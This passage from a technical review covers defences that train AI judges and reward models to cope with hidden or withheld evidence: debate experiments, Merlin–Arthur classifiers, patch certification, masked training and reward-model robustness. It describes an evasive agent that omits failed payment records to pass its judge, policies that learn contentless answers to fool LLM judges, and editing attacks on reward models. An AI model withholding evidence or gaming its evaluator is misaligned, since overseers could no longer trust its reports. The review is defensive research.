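|---|---|---|
| One agent | 94.4% | 75.5% |
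| Two agents, each choosing two cells in one turn | 93.3–94.1% | 75.3–76.1% |
| Two agents, alternating single cells | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

Consultancy now did as well as the better form of debate. When the judge could not see the claim, it reached 95.8% on MNIST with one agent and at most 92.3% with two. On CIFAR-10, debate led by about one point when search was equal, but the researchers estimate that this difference is not statistically significant. They cannot clearly explain why alternating single cells did worse.

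With a full-strength consultant, the frozen judge scored 90.4% on MNIST and 50.6% on whitened clothing, so the gain from training looks very large on the harder images. Some of that gain could come from the smaller search, since the frozen judge faced a consultant that tried all 58,905 masks. But more search seems to have helped the trained judges. In a separate set of runs on whitened clothing, judges trained with a consultant that searched 1,296 masks reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for 324 masks. Although strong optimisation greatly reduced the frozen judge's accuracy, it may be harmless or even useful when the judge learns from its results.

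A judge that sees the agent's claim learns mostly to accept it, and its accuracy matched the agent's almost exactly in every run. The agents still had to name the right class most of the time to get a high score, because the judge had learned to mark down claims that the revealed cells showed to be false. Shuffling the record of which agent had revealed which cell made little difference to this judge. Shuffling had a larger effect when the judge could not see the claim, lowering accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% in one case.

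The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the details of the reward. Under one set of rules, the opponent also named a class at the start and could name the same one as the first agent. The two agents then often named the same digit, so neither had a reason to reveal anything useful. The accuracy of a judge that could not see their claims fell to about 58%, roughly the same as on random cells. Accuracy rose to between 81% and 88% when the opponent named its class only after all the cells were visible.

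In another variant, the researchers trained the judge only to predict whether the first agent's claim was correct. With ten of the thirteen judges, the agents ended up naming the right class about 10% of the time, no better than chance, even though the judges' training loss fell steadily. One likely reason is that once most claims are false, a judge can lower its loss by rejecting nearly everything, which gives the agent no incentive to be right. Training the judge to name the class instead avoided this failure, but that depends on a short list of possible answers.

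On-policy training also needs the true label for every image, but developers often use a judge because they have no labels. Irving and colleagues declined to train the judge and the agents together because doing so requires knowing the truth, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. The 2026 researchers accept that real judges cannot always be trained this way. They trained theirs to test whether debate helps once a judge has no easily exploited errors, and found that it apparently does not help in this setting.

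However, this setting may be unfavourable for debate. The judges were very small networks that read four patches of an image, and averaging over random patches already gave 93.5% accuracy on digits. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it, so random selection could be a much weaker baseline for text. Debaters who argue in words can also do some of the judge's reasoning. The researchers tried a minimal form of this by letting agents attach one bit to each cell, but the agents mostly used the bits to repeat the claim, and accuracy barely changed.

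### When the choice of evidence gives away the answer

Training on chosen evidence has a further risk if the selector has its own weights, because the selector can learn to pass the answer to the judge through which pixels it chooses, regardless of what they contain. For example, it could show the top-left pixel for every 0 and the pixel next to it for every 1, and the judge would only have to look at the position.

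Jethani and colleagues examined L2X, which trains a selector and a classifier together to show which parts of an input matter. On MNIST, it reached 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel per image. One pixel can't identify a digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit and signalled it to the classifier through its choice of pixel. The selected pixel therefore doesn't explain the decision, even though the classification is accurate.

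Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, produced the same failure deliberately. They added four solid rectangles to images of the digits 0 to 4 and trained a selector to show a classifier as little of each image as possible. The selector often revealed parts of the rectangles and avoided the digit, yet the classifier was still about 99% accurate. When they uncovered an extra random patch of each image, accuracy on some digits dropped to about 33%. Training with such patches from the start made the exact outline of the visible area an unreliable signal, and the selector then concentrated on the digits. Accuracy with the extra patches averaged above 93%.

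Another remedy is to add a selector that works against the judge. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) studies a prover that always argues for the verdict "1" and a verifier that must determine whether that verdict is correct. In the simplest case, the prover knows a single bit. It can send that bit, which it cannot forge, or one of several meaningless messages, like an agent that can withhold a payment record but not alter it.

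When the prover and verifier learned at the same time, the verifier came to accept only the unforgeable "1" and treat everything else as a "0", much like the sceptical buyer in the economists' models. The paper proves that gradient descent reaches this outcome under mild conditions. If the prover commits to its behaviour first, it learns to send only meaningless messages, and the verifier can only guess.

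The same paper has a test with small images, each containing a red or blue plus sign. The verifier can look at only part of the image, and the prover suggests where. The researchers trained one verifier with a prover that always argued for the same verdict and another with a prover that always helped. They then froze both and trained a new prover to fool them. The verifier used to a helpful prover accepted every image it should have rejected. The other rejected all of them, or 99% when the researchers searched directly for misleading suggestions. (The paper's tables call this figure precision, but it must be specificity, since a verifier that accepts every true case cannot have a precision of zero.)

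### Merlin, Morgana and a judge that may abstain

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a guarantee about the evidence. The judge, Arthur, sees parts of an image chosen by one of two selectors. Merlin is helpful and chooses parts that lead to the right class, while Morgana is hostile and chooses parts that lead to a wrong one. Arthur does not know which selector chose the evidence and may answer "Don't know".

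The paper illustrates the game with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Morgana could then make Arthur answer "island" for a picture of a boat by showing him the sky. To avoid this error, Arthur has to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to show something that appears only in pictures of one class, such as the boat itself.

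Unlike a classifier trained against worst-case deletion, Arthur can rely completely on the boat, because "Don't know" is an acceptable answer when Morgana hides the boat.

Two measurements describe how well the game is going:

- Completeness is the probability that Arthur names the right class from Merlin's evidence.
- Soundness is the probability that Arthur either names the right class or abstains when Morgana selects the evidence.

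Both matter, because a judge that always abstains is perfectly sound and a judge that follows a secret code can be perfectly complete. Arthur trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = −(1 − γ) · log p_Merlin(right) − γ · log[ p_Morgana(right) + p_Morgana("Don't know") ]

Here p_Merlin and p_Morgana are Arthur's probabilities after seeing each selector's evidence. The experiments set γ above one half to favour soundness.

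The guarantee concerns precision. Take the piece of evidence that Merlin shows for one image, find all the other images that contain the same piece, and ask how many belong to the same class. A value of 1 means that the piece settles the class, and 0.5 means that it is worthless when there are two equally common classes. Let e_c be the completeness error and e_s the soundness error, each for the class where it is worse. For two equally common classes:

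precision ≥ 1 − e_c − r · e_s / (1 − e_c + r · e_s)

If e_c is 0.05 and e_s is 0.02, precision is at least 0.93 when r is 1. This lower bound drops to 0.78 when r is 10 and to 0.27, which is too low to be useful, when r is 100.

The factor r combines two quantities. The first is how often Morgana finds evidence that Merlin could have used, compared with Merlin's own success rate. A weak Morgana makes Arthur look sounder than it is, so r rises. The second is a property of the dataset that Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. In their example, one class has six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with six fish. The other has six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with all six fruits. Merlin can show a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. This works for twelve of the fourteen pictures, and Morgana can exploit it in only two,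 even though each fruit and fish appears exactly once in each class and so doesn't help tell the classes apart.

Nobody can currently measure this correlation for a realistic set of images, so the guarantee depends on assuming that it is small. Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of digits, such as 2s and 4s, where they could estimate precision by finding other images with the same pixels. The bound never exceeded the estimate and was close to it when Merlin could show many pixels. It fell sharply when Merlin could show only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two classes.

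Their test on census data more closely resembles the earlier examples of strategic withholding. They trained the system to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. With no Morgana in the training loss, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur discriminated successfully without seeing the person's sex. When training also required soundness, Merlin showed sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance, so the system could no longer discriminate.

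The researchers had first removed marital status and relationship from the data because both are strongly correlated with sex, and Merlin could have used them as substitutes for it. The guarantee is that evidence is informative about the class in the data, but such evidence can still be a proxy or a shortcut.

### From pixels to concepts

Merlin–Arthur classifiers work badly on complex images if the selectors, Merlin and Morgana, choose individual pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2026) therefore has them choose from a list of concepts. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image, to score each image against a fixed vocabulary taken from web captions. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur sees nothing else. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects, a different model supplies the concepts, and the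 selectors choose 12.

The table compares the two versions, in percent. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary image classifier that sees the whole picture.

| Dataset | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes) | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 76.0 |
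| COCOLogic (photographs with logical rules) | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 | 65.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (generated scenes) | 96.6 | 99.99 | 98.9 | 100 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (generated scenes) | 97.6 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 100 | 98.7 |

The method worked much better on photographs when it used concepts instead of pixels. The pixel version's soundness on CIFAR-100 was already 96.3%, but it named the right class for only 15.3% of images even with Merlin's help. The concept version outperformed the ordinary classifier on two of the three sets of photographs, probably in part because CLIP had already been trained extensively on images and text. On ImageNet, it was 9 points behind the ordinary classifier.

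The soundness figures for photographs may be too high, because Morgana was a two-layer network and a more thorough search might find misleading concepts that it missed. Turan and colleagues do not calculate the precision bound for these images and treat the theory as motivation for their method. The bound requires the same evidence to recur across images, and finely graded CLIP scores almost never repeat. Arthur also depends entirely on the concept model, which may miss the decisive detail or describe it wrongly before either selector is applied.

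The team also tested whether Morgana discourages shortcuts. In one version of the generated scenes, features such as grey cubes were associated with a particular class in training but not in the test. When 1% of the training and validation images lacked the shortcut, the concept verifier scored 97.1% on the three-class test, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary nonlinear classifier using the same concepts. Without any such images, the verifier scored 94.2% and the ordinary classifier 95.0%, although the paper's text reports the verifier as ahead here too. On the seven-class version, the verifier scored higher in both cases. Morgana, the hostile selector, can only show what an image contains, so if grey cubes appear in just one class during training, Morgana cannot use them to mislead Arthur.

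## Training evaluators on masked inputs

An evaluator trained only on complete inputs has no examples of how to score incomplete ones. Developers can supply examples by hiding parts of the training inputs, but they must then decide what the evaluator should output for a masked input. They can keep the original label, require only that the score stay the same when irrelevant parts change, or change the label to "insufficient" or "wrong". (Rubric Dropout instead hides criteria from the reward while the judge still reads the whole answer.) Much of the research uses image classifiers, for which keeping the label is usually reasonable, because a dog with its paws covered is still recognisable as a dog.

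### Keeping the label

In random masking, chance decides which parts to hide, and the label doesn't change. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise this average loss:

E_(x,y) E_m [ loss( f_θ(x[m]), y ) ]

Here f_θ is the network and y is the correct label. The loss is small when the network gives y a high probability. The averages run over the training examples and the random masks m. For images, x[m] usually has black or grey pixels in place of the hidden ones. Cutout, a common form of random masking, blanks out squares at random positions.

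Sometimes the mask hides everything that identifies the dog. The network can't recover the label from a lawn and a fence, so it does best by learning how often each label appears with such a background. This averages over the hidden values, which also suits a judge when payment records are missing from its input by chance.

In some tasks, researchers can calculate that average and use it as the label. In *Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated how treatments affect groups of people described by ten yes-or-no traits. Almost none of the 1,024 fully described groups had enough data, so they added groups with some traits left unspecified and calculated each one's label from data averaged over everyone who fitted the description. Training on these masked descriptions also improved the estimates for fully described groups.

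### Certifying a prediction with two masks

A classifier that still works on masked images can help defend against adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to make a classifier misclassify an image. The attacker can put any pixels inside one small square anywhere in the image. The defender knows the square's maximum size but not its position.

The defence in *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a grid of overlapping masks, arranged so that any allowed patch fits entirely inside at least one of them. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 39-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, a grid of 36 masks needs a spacing of 31 pixels and a mask width of 69. The defence then works in three steps:

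1. Classify the image under each mask alone. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If all of these two-mask predictions agree with the original one, return that label.
3. If no dissenting prediction passes this test, return the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues prove that if the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no allowed patch can make the defence return a wrong label for that image.

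To prove this, suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image. At least one mask covers the patch completely, and under that mask the image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. The predictions in step 1 therefore can't all agree on a wrong label. In step 2, for any wrong prediction, at least one second mask covers the patch, which restores the right label and breaks the agreement. Step 3 can't return a wrong majority label either, because the mask that covers the patch would have produced a correct dissenting prediction that passed step 2.

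Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet the condition, and it is a lower bound on accuracy under any allowed attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues reached 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image, and 83.9% accuracy without an attack. Certification requires the true label, so it measures performance on a test set and can't guarantee a correct prediction for a new image.

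### Training on the hardest masks

With 36 masks, there are 666 ways to apply one or two of them, and a single wrong prediction is enough to lose the certificate. Random masking mostly prepares a classifier for typical masks. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, trained on the hardest masks instead, which replaces the average over masks with a maximum:

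E_(x,y) max_m [ loss( f_θ(x[m]), y ) ]

This is the worst-case deletion that Globerson and Roweis solved for linear classifiers by sorting the features. A neural network allows no such shortcut, and trying all 666 combinations for every training image would take too long. Saha and colleagues search greedily:

1. Apply each mask alone and keep the one with the highest loss.
2. Leave that mask in place, add each of the others in turn, and keep the worst pair found.
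3. Train on the image under both masks, with its original label.

This takes 71 runs of the classifier per image. A faster version tries nine large masks, then only the small masks that cover the worst large one, which takes 26 runs. The search has to continue throughout training because the hardest masks change as the network learns. On-policy judges train in a similar loop, except that agents choose evidence to win a verdict, while the search here is only for masks that raise the loss.

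In one comparison on ImageNet with nine masks, the faster greedy search gave a certified accuracy of 51.2%, almost as high as the 51.6% from trying every pair. Certified accuracy was 46.9% when the masks covered whatever a heat map marked as most important to the classifier. Training with masks drawn at random from the defence's own set gave 45.1%, no better than the 45.8% from ordinary Cutout, so the improvement came from choosing hard masks.

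Traffic signs are a harder case because a small symbol in the middle often determines the class. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that a mask at the edge of a sign caused errors about 3% of the time in a normally trained network, while each of the four central masks caused errors 50% to 59% of the time. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

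The training method draws two masks at random for each image instead of searching for the hardest ones. The first comes from all 36 masks. The second comes from the central 16 half the time and from all 36 otherwise. The network then trains on the image under both masks with its original label.

The table compares the two studies, using 36 masks throughout. The last column shows accuracy with the defence running but no attack.

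| Images and patch size | Network | Change in training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 3% | Vision transformer | Random to hardest masks | 58.1% → 62.3% | 83.1% → 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs), 2.4% | Vision transformer | Random to hardest masks | 69.1% → 74.5% | 92.4% → 92.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 2.4% | ResNet | Random to hardest masks | 55.5% → 67.5% | 95.2% → 95.3% |
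| Traffic signs, 2.4% | Small convolutional network | No masks to centre-biased masks | 1.7% → 53.5% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
| Traffic signs, 2.4% | ResNet | No masks to centre-biased masks | 4.8% → 60.0% | 96.1% → 93.7% |

The far larger gains reported on traffic signs are relative to networks trained without masks. PatchCleanser normally trains with Cutout, and Saxena and colleagues did not test that version on traffic signs, so it is unclear how much the bias towards the centre added. They also trained each network only once.

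On signs attacked with real digital patches, the defence lowered the normally trained ResNet's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6% because the masks themselves caused errors. But the ResNet trained with masks reached 85.7% with the defence.

These gains can't come from recovering digits that a mask has completely hidden, because speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 then look the same, and no amount of training could get all three right. The masks must often have left parts of the digits or other clues in the image visible. When a mask leaves nothing informative, keeping the label only trains the network to guess.

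### When the blank itself misleads

A network trained without blanks in its images may process them as part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and tested a ResNet trained on complete images. Depending on which squares were missing, it classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Across many photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and crosswords. When a quarter of the image was missing, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original content.

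A convolutional network such as a ResNet slides its filters over an unbroken grid of pixels, so researchers can't leave a pixel out and have to put some colour in its place. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and processes them as a list, so researchers can drop the hidden patches. The transformer in this study usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

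After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half of each image removed at random, its predictions changed much less often when squares were blacked out. The same retraining made little difference to the transformer, whose input had never included black squares.

The problem also affects removal tests like those run on reward models. A large change after a deletion may mean that the deleted part mattered, or only that the remaining input was unusual. Jain and colleagues found this problem with LIME, a method that hides regions of an image to find which ones a prediction depends on. Blanking the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet's predictions about as quickly as blanking random ones. For the transformer, the highest-ranked regions mattered much more.

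The outline of a masked area can also reveal what it hides. Covering only the sunglasses in a photograph of a face leaves a blank shaped like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by covering the main object in each photograph with a mask that matched its outline. They then cut the mask into four pieces and moved each piece to the opposite corner, which destroyed the outline but kept the masked area the same size.

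The broken mask leaves more of the object visible, so a network that ignores outlines should do much better with it. For classes with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks, the improvement was much smaller with black or grey blanks than with a method designed to hide the outline. Colour may be part of the reason, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.

Layer masking removes the hidden area at every stage of the network's processing and fills in a narrow border from neighbouring values, so that the filters don't react to a sharp edge. It requires no retraining. With this method, a ResNet stayed above 70% accuracy when half of the image was missing in small squares.

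Training on blanks did not fully solve the outline problem. A ResNet whose original training included grey blanks handled missing areas well, but it still seemed to use the outline for some classes, including sunglasses. Training with random grey rectangles prepares a network for grey areas, but it does not discourage the use of an outline that identifies an object. In the digit experiment by Zhmoginov and colleagues, uncovering extra random patches did discourage this, because it made the outline unreliable.

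Blanks in a text record can leak information in the same way, as the evasive agent's missing payment records do.

### Ignoring only what is irrelevant

Random masking keeps the same label no matter which part of the input it hides. A more selective method identifies the parts that shouldn't matter and trains the evaluator to ignore only those. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) does this with a reward model for a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour.

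The reward model scores each state of the scene, given as 19 numbers describing positions and rotations. It has to learn what a user wants from a few demonstrations, which are usually ambiguous. If a user guides the arm around the laptop, the path may also happen to stay close to the person, and the demonstration doesn't show which of the two the user cared about.

An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" helps to settle this. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant. Let m_j be 1 if number j is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let s^(j) be the state s after a random amount between 0 and 1 has been added to number j alone. For instruction u, the training penalty is:

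L_mask = Σ_s Σ_j m_j · | r_θ(s^(j) | u) − r_θ(s | u) |

The sum covers every state in a demonstration, and training averages it over the demonstrations. The full loss is L_IRL + λ · L_mask, where L_IRL is low when the model assigns high probability to the demonstrated paths, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If a slight change in the person's position raises the score from 2.0 to 2.6, the penalty for that state rises by 0.6. Moving the laptop adds nothing to the penalty, because the instruction makes its position relevant.

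The penalty discourages the reward model from using numbers that GPT-4o marks as irrelevant, but strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a marking mistake. Setting those numbers to zero would be simpler, but if GPT-4o marked the laptop's position as irrelevant by mistake, the reward model would never receive it. Changing a number by a random amount also keeps the input looking like an ordinary scene, which probably avoids the problem that black squares caused in the ResNet.

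In simulation, Hwang and colleagues measured how often each reward model preferred the better of two paths. Their method did up to 15% better than an earlier one that gave the reward model the instruction as an input, and the earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. Setting the masked numbers to zero also beat the earlier method when the masks were perfect. With masks from GPT-4o, zeroing performed poorly, while the penalty still helped.

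Vague instructions produced worse masks. When the instruction was just "Stay away" or "Table", only 53% of the numbers that GPT-4o marked as relevant really were, compared with 79% for clear instructions. The team therefore had GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path and rewrite the instruction accordingly, which raised the figure to 71%.

The results carried over to a real robot arm, for which two experts provided 1,200 demonstrations. With GPT-4o's masks, the gap between the paths the reward model chose and the best available path was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method. However, the task was narrow, and the reward model always received a complete list of numbers. The penalty trains it to ignore certain inputs but doesn't train it to handle a missing one, such as the laptop's position. The text-only twin for image reward models has a similar aim and also doesn't train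 the model to handle missing inputs.

### Changing the label to "insufficient"

If the missing part was decisive, the correct verdict may be that the remaining input doesn't settle the question. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) trained fact-checking models to recognise such cases. Each model read a claim with evidence from Wikipedia, and two of the three datasets included the verdict "not enough information".

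The researchers deleted sentences or optional phrases from the evidence, leaving the rest grammatical. One claim was that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Once "heavily" is deleted from the evidence, it shows only that Rutowski revised the screenplay. For 3,000 such cases, people judged whether the remaining evidence was still sufficient. The models had classified all of these cases correctly before the deletion.

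Ordinary fact-checking models often failed to detect important deletions, catching only 21% when the missing word was an adverb and 63% when it was part of a date. Agreement among the three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, was reliable only when they found the evidence insufficient. People agreed with that judgment in 972 of 1,000 cases, but disagreed in 430 of 1,000 when all three models found the evidence sufficient.

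This made it possible to label new training examples without paying people:

1. Take a claim and evidence that settles it, and delete a phrase or sentence.
2. Give the result to the two models that are not being trained.
3. If both find the evidence insufficient, add the example with the label "not enough information". (One dataset has no such label, so there the new label is "not supported".)
4. Also add the complete evidence with an extra sentence that shares words with the claim but isn't needed, and keep the original label.
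5. Finally, add that extra sentence on its own, labelled as insufficient.

The model therefore learns to change its verdict when decisive evidence is removed, but not when irrelevant text is added. Atanasova and colleagues report gains of up to 17.8 F1 points in detecting insufficient evidence, although the largest gain in their detailed results is 16.8, from 58.2 to 75.0. Performance on the main task, fact-checking, also improved by up to 2.6 points.

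The training also reduced guessing from the claim alone. Before training, BERT treated 36% of the claims in one dataset as settled even with no evidence, and after training it did so for less than 1%. On evidence written for a different claim, RoBERTa's detection rate rose from 81.9% to 94.7% on FEVER, the best-known of the three datasets. ALBERT was an exception on another dataset, where its rate fell by 5 points.

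The labelling method keeps only deletions that two models already notice. All three models missed 430 cases, which shows how many important deletions the method may leave out. Missing adverbs are probably common among these. Human labels would cost more but could cover them. There is also a trade-off between recognising insufficient evidence and recognising sufficient evidence. Before the extra training, ALBERT was the best of the three at the first and the worst at the second.

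### Changing the label to "wrong"

Sometimes material is missing because the answer itself is incomplete. If a student writes one introductory sentence and stops, a teacher can mark the solution as incomplete without more evidence. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) found that many language-model judges accept answers with no real content, even when they have a correct reference answer for comparison. A policy trained against such a judge can learn to give empty answers instead of solving problems.

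To fix the problem, they built a judge called Master-RM using only ordinary questions. They took 20,000 examples from an existing training set of 160,000 and had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each question. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just announces what the solution will do, and labelled it "no". They added these to the original set and trained the judge on all 180,000 examples to predict whether each answer matched the reference.

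The table compares three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The false acceptance rate is the share of contentless answers that the judge accepted, averaged across five sets of questions. VerifyBench is a separate test of ordinary judging.

| Training | False acceptance rate | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| 160,000 original examples | 1.1% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
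| Original examples plus 20,000 truncated answers | 0.1% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the original examples. Adding the truncated answers still removed most of the remaining errors, and in the worst case it lowered the false acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. It had little effect on ordinary judging, and agreement with people was almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that adding many negative examples made the judge reject too much.

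The label "wrong" is appropriate here because the policy controls how much of the solution it writes. The label would be unfair if a faulty connection had cut off a complete answer before it reached the judge. The automatic label is also mistaken when the first sentence contains the whole answer, which may happen with easy questions.

### What the wrong label rule costs

This choice makes a large difference in the refund example. Suppose again that an agent claims to have paid 1,000 refunds, but only 900 went through. A developer trains a judge on conversations with some payment records hidden at random, using one of the four rules below for the hidden records. The developer then applies the judge to either the faulty server, which loses one record in ten, or the evasive agent, which leaves out 90 records of failed payments and 45 of successful ones.

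| Rule for a hidden record | What the judge learns | Result with the faulty server | Result with the evasive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original label | A blank usually goes with a successful payment | Passes 10 failed refunds | Passes 90 failed refunds |
| Penalise any effect of the record on the score | The record never matters | Passes all 100 failed refunds | Passes all 100 failed refunds |
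| Label it "insufficient" | A blank leaves the case open | Leaves 100 cases unresolved | Leaves 135 cases unresolved |
| Label it "wrong" | A blank means the claim fails | Fails 90 genuine refunds | Fails 45 genuine refunds |

Only "insufficient" avoids wrong verdicts in both situations, but someone then has to resolve at least 10% of cases. The worst mistake is to treat the record as irrelevant, because a strong enough penalty makes the judge ignore it even when it is present and shows an error.

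The ranking is different when the customer's greeting is masked. Keeping the label and penalising any effect of the mask on the score are both correct. A judge trained to call such conversations "insufficient" would refuse to decide clear cases, and one trained to call them "wrong" would fail genuine refunds because the greeting was missing.

No single labelling rule fits every deletion, even within one kind of evidence. Of the 3,000 deletions that people checked for Atanasova and colleagues, 2,225 removed something the verdict needed and 775 did not. Labelling all of them "insufficient" would have mislabelled 26%, and keeping their original labels would have mislabelled 74%. These shares depend on how the researchers chose the cases.

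A developer who has the complete records can choose the label case by case, for example by replacing the hidden part with other plausible versions and checking whether the correct verdict changes. If a hidden record of a successful payment could have been an error message, and the agent's reply would read the same either way, the masked conversation should get the label "insufficient". If the agent has admitted the failure, the original label should stand.

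## Whether gains carry over to judging AI output

Most of the evidence that masked training works comes from image classifiers, and the gains may not carry over to judging AI agents. Training on one kind of change to the input may not protect against another, a method that works for one scoring task may fail on another, and what a network learns from images may be useless for text. Researchers have tested some of these possibilities, but there seems to be no published test of whether training on masked inputs in one domain makes a reward model or judge robust to hidden evidence in another.

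### From paraphrases to other changes of wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered items from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as rephrasing the text, adding typos or putting rows of quotation marks around it. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct solutions all give the final answer in a box and the wrong ones give it under a heading. Swapping these formats lowered accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case.

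Their remedy trains a reward model to score an answer and a paraphrase of it alike. With s for the human rating of answer a to question q, and a′ for the paraphrase, training minimises the average of:

(r(q, a) − s)² + α · (r(q, a) − r(q, a′))²

They set α to 10. Suppose people rated an answer 4, and the model gives it 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.2. The first term, the squared difference between the model's score and the human rating, is 0.04. The second, α times the squared gap between the model's two scores, is 3.6, so training mainly reduces that gap.

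The added training data contained only paraphrases of chat answers, but the model also handled most of the other changes better. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the better answer.

| RewardBench subset | Ordinary model, original items | Ordinary model, altered items | Paraphrase-trained, original items | Paraphrase-trained, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
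| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On difficult chat questions, the accuracy lost from altering the items fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. But about half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point drop in accuracy on the original items, while accuracy on the altered items rose by only 3.6 points. On safety questions, the paraphrase-trained model did worse on both the original and altered items, perhaps because its training data had no examples devoted to safety.

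Training on paraphrases still made the model more robust to other changes. On difficult chat questions, the loss from those changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4). This is odd for a model trained only on paraphrases, and it suggests that the penalty made the model less sensitive to its input in general. When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to improve a chat model's answers, a language-model judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained one in up to 59% of comparisons.

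None of the 28 changes hides evidence. The closest one deletes a random word from the prompt and another from the answer, and the team redrew any deletion that changed the meaning too much. The correct ranking is the same after every change, so a model should never react. But a judge should react if a payment record disappears, and a model that has become less sensitive in general may do so less readily. The benchmark can't detect that fault because it leaves out changes that alter the meaning.

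### From search engines to reward models

Search engines also use models that score text. A retriever selects candidate passages for a query, and a reranker reads each passage together with the query and puts the best first. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained retrievers, rerankers and reward models and attacked all three in similar ways.

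In the editing attacks on reward models, a program altered a rejected answer for up to 512 rounds, or until the answer outscored the preferred one. It kept the 16 most promising versions after each round. In the insertion attack, the program added an unrelated sentence to a good answer and succeeded if the score rose.

The main defence puts altered texts into the training data and penalises the model when an altered text a* outscores the original:

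w · ( [ r(q, a*) − r(q, a) ]₊ )²

w sets the strength of the penalty, and [ ]₊ turns negative values into 0, as in the hinge loss. The paraphrase penalty applies to any change in the score, but this one allows the score to fall. The truthfulness condition from the theory of strategic withholding has the same form, since it requires that a file never get a better result with something hidden. A developer could therefore use a version with evidence missing as a* and train a judge so that withholding evidence doesn't raise the score. Tamber and colleagues did not try this with missing context.

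The table shows the success rate of each attack on a reward model, in percent. Guided swaps use the reward model's gradients to choose replacement words, while plausible swaps use words to which a language model assigns high probability in context. The combined training leaves out paraphrases and adds small disturbances to the model's internal representation of each word.

| Training | Character and word edits | Guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
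|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Character and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

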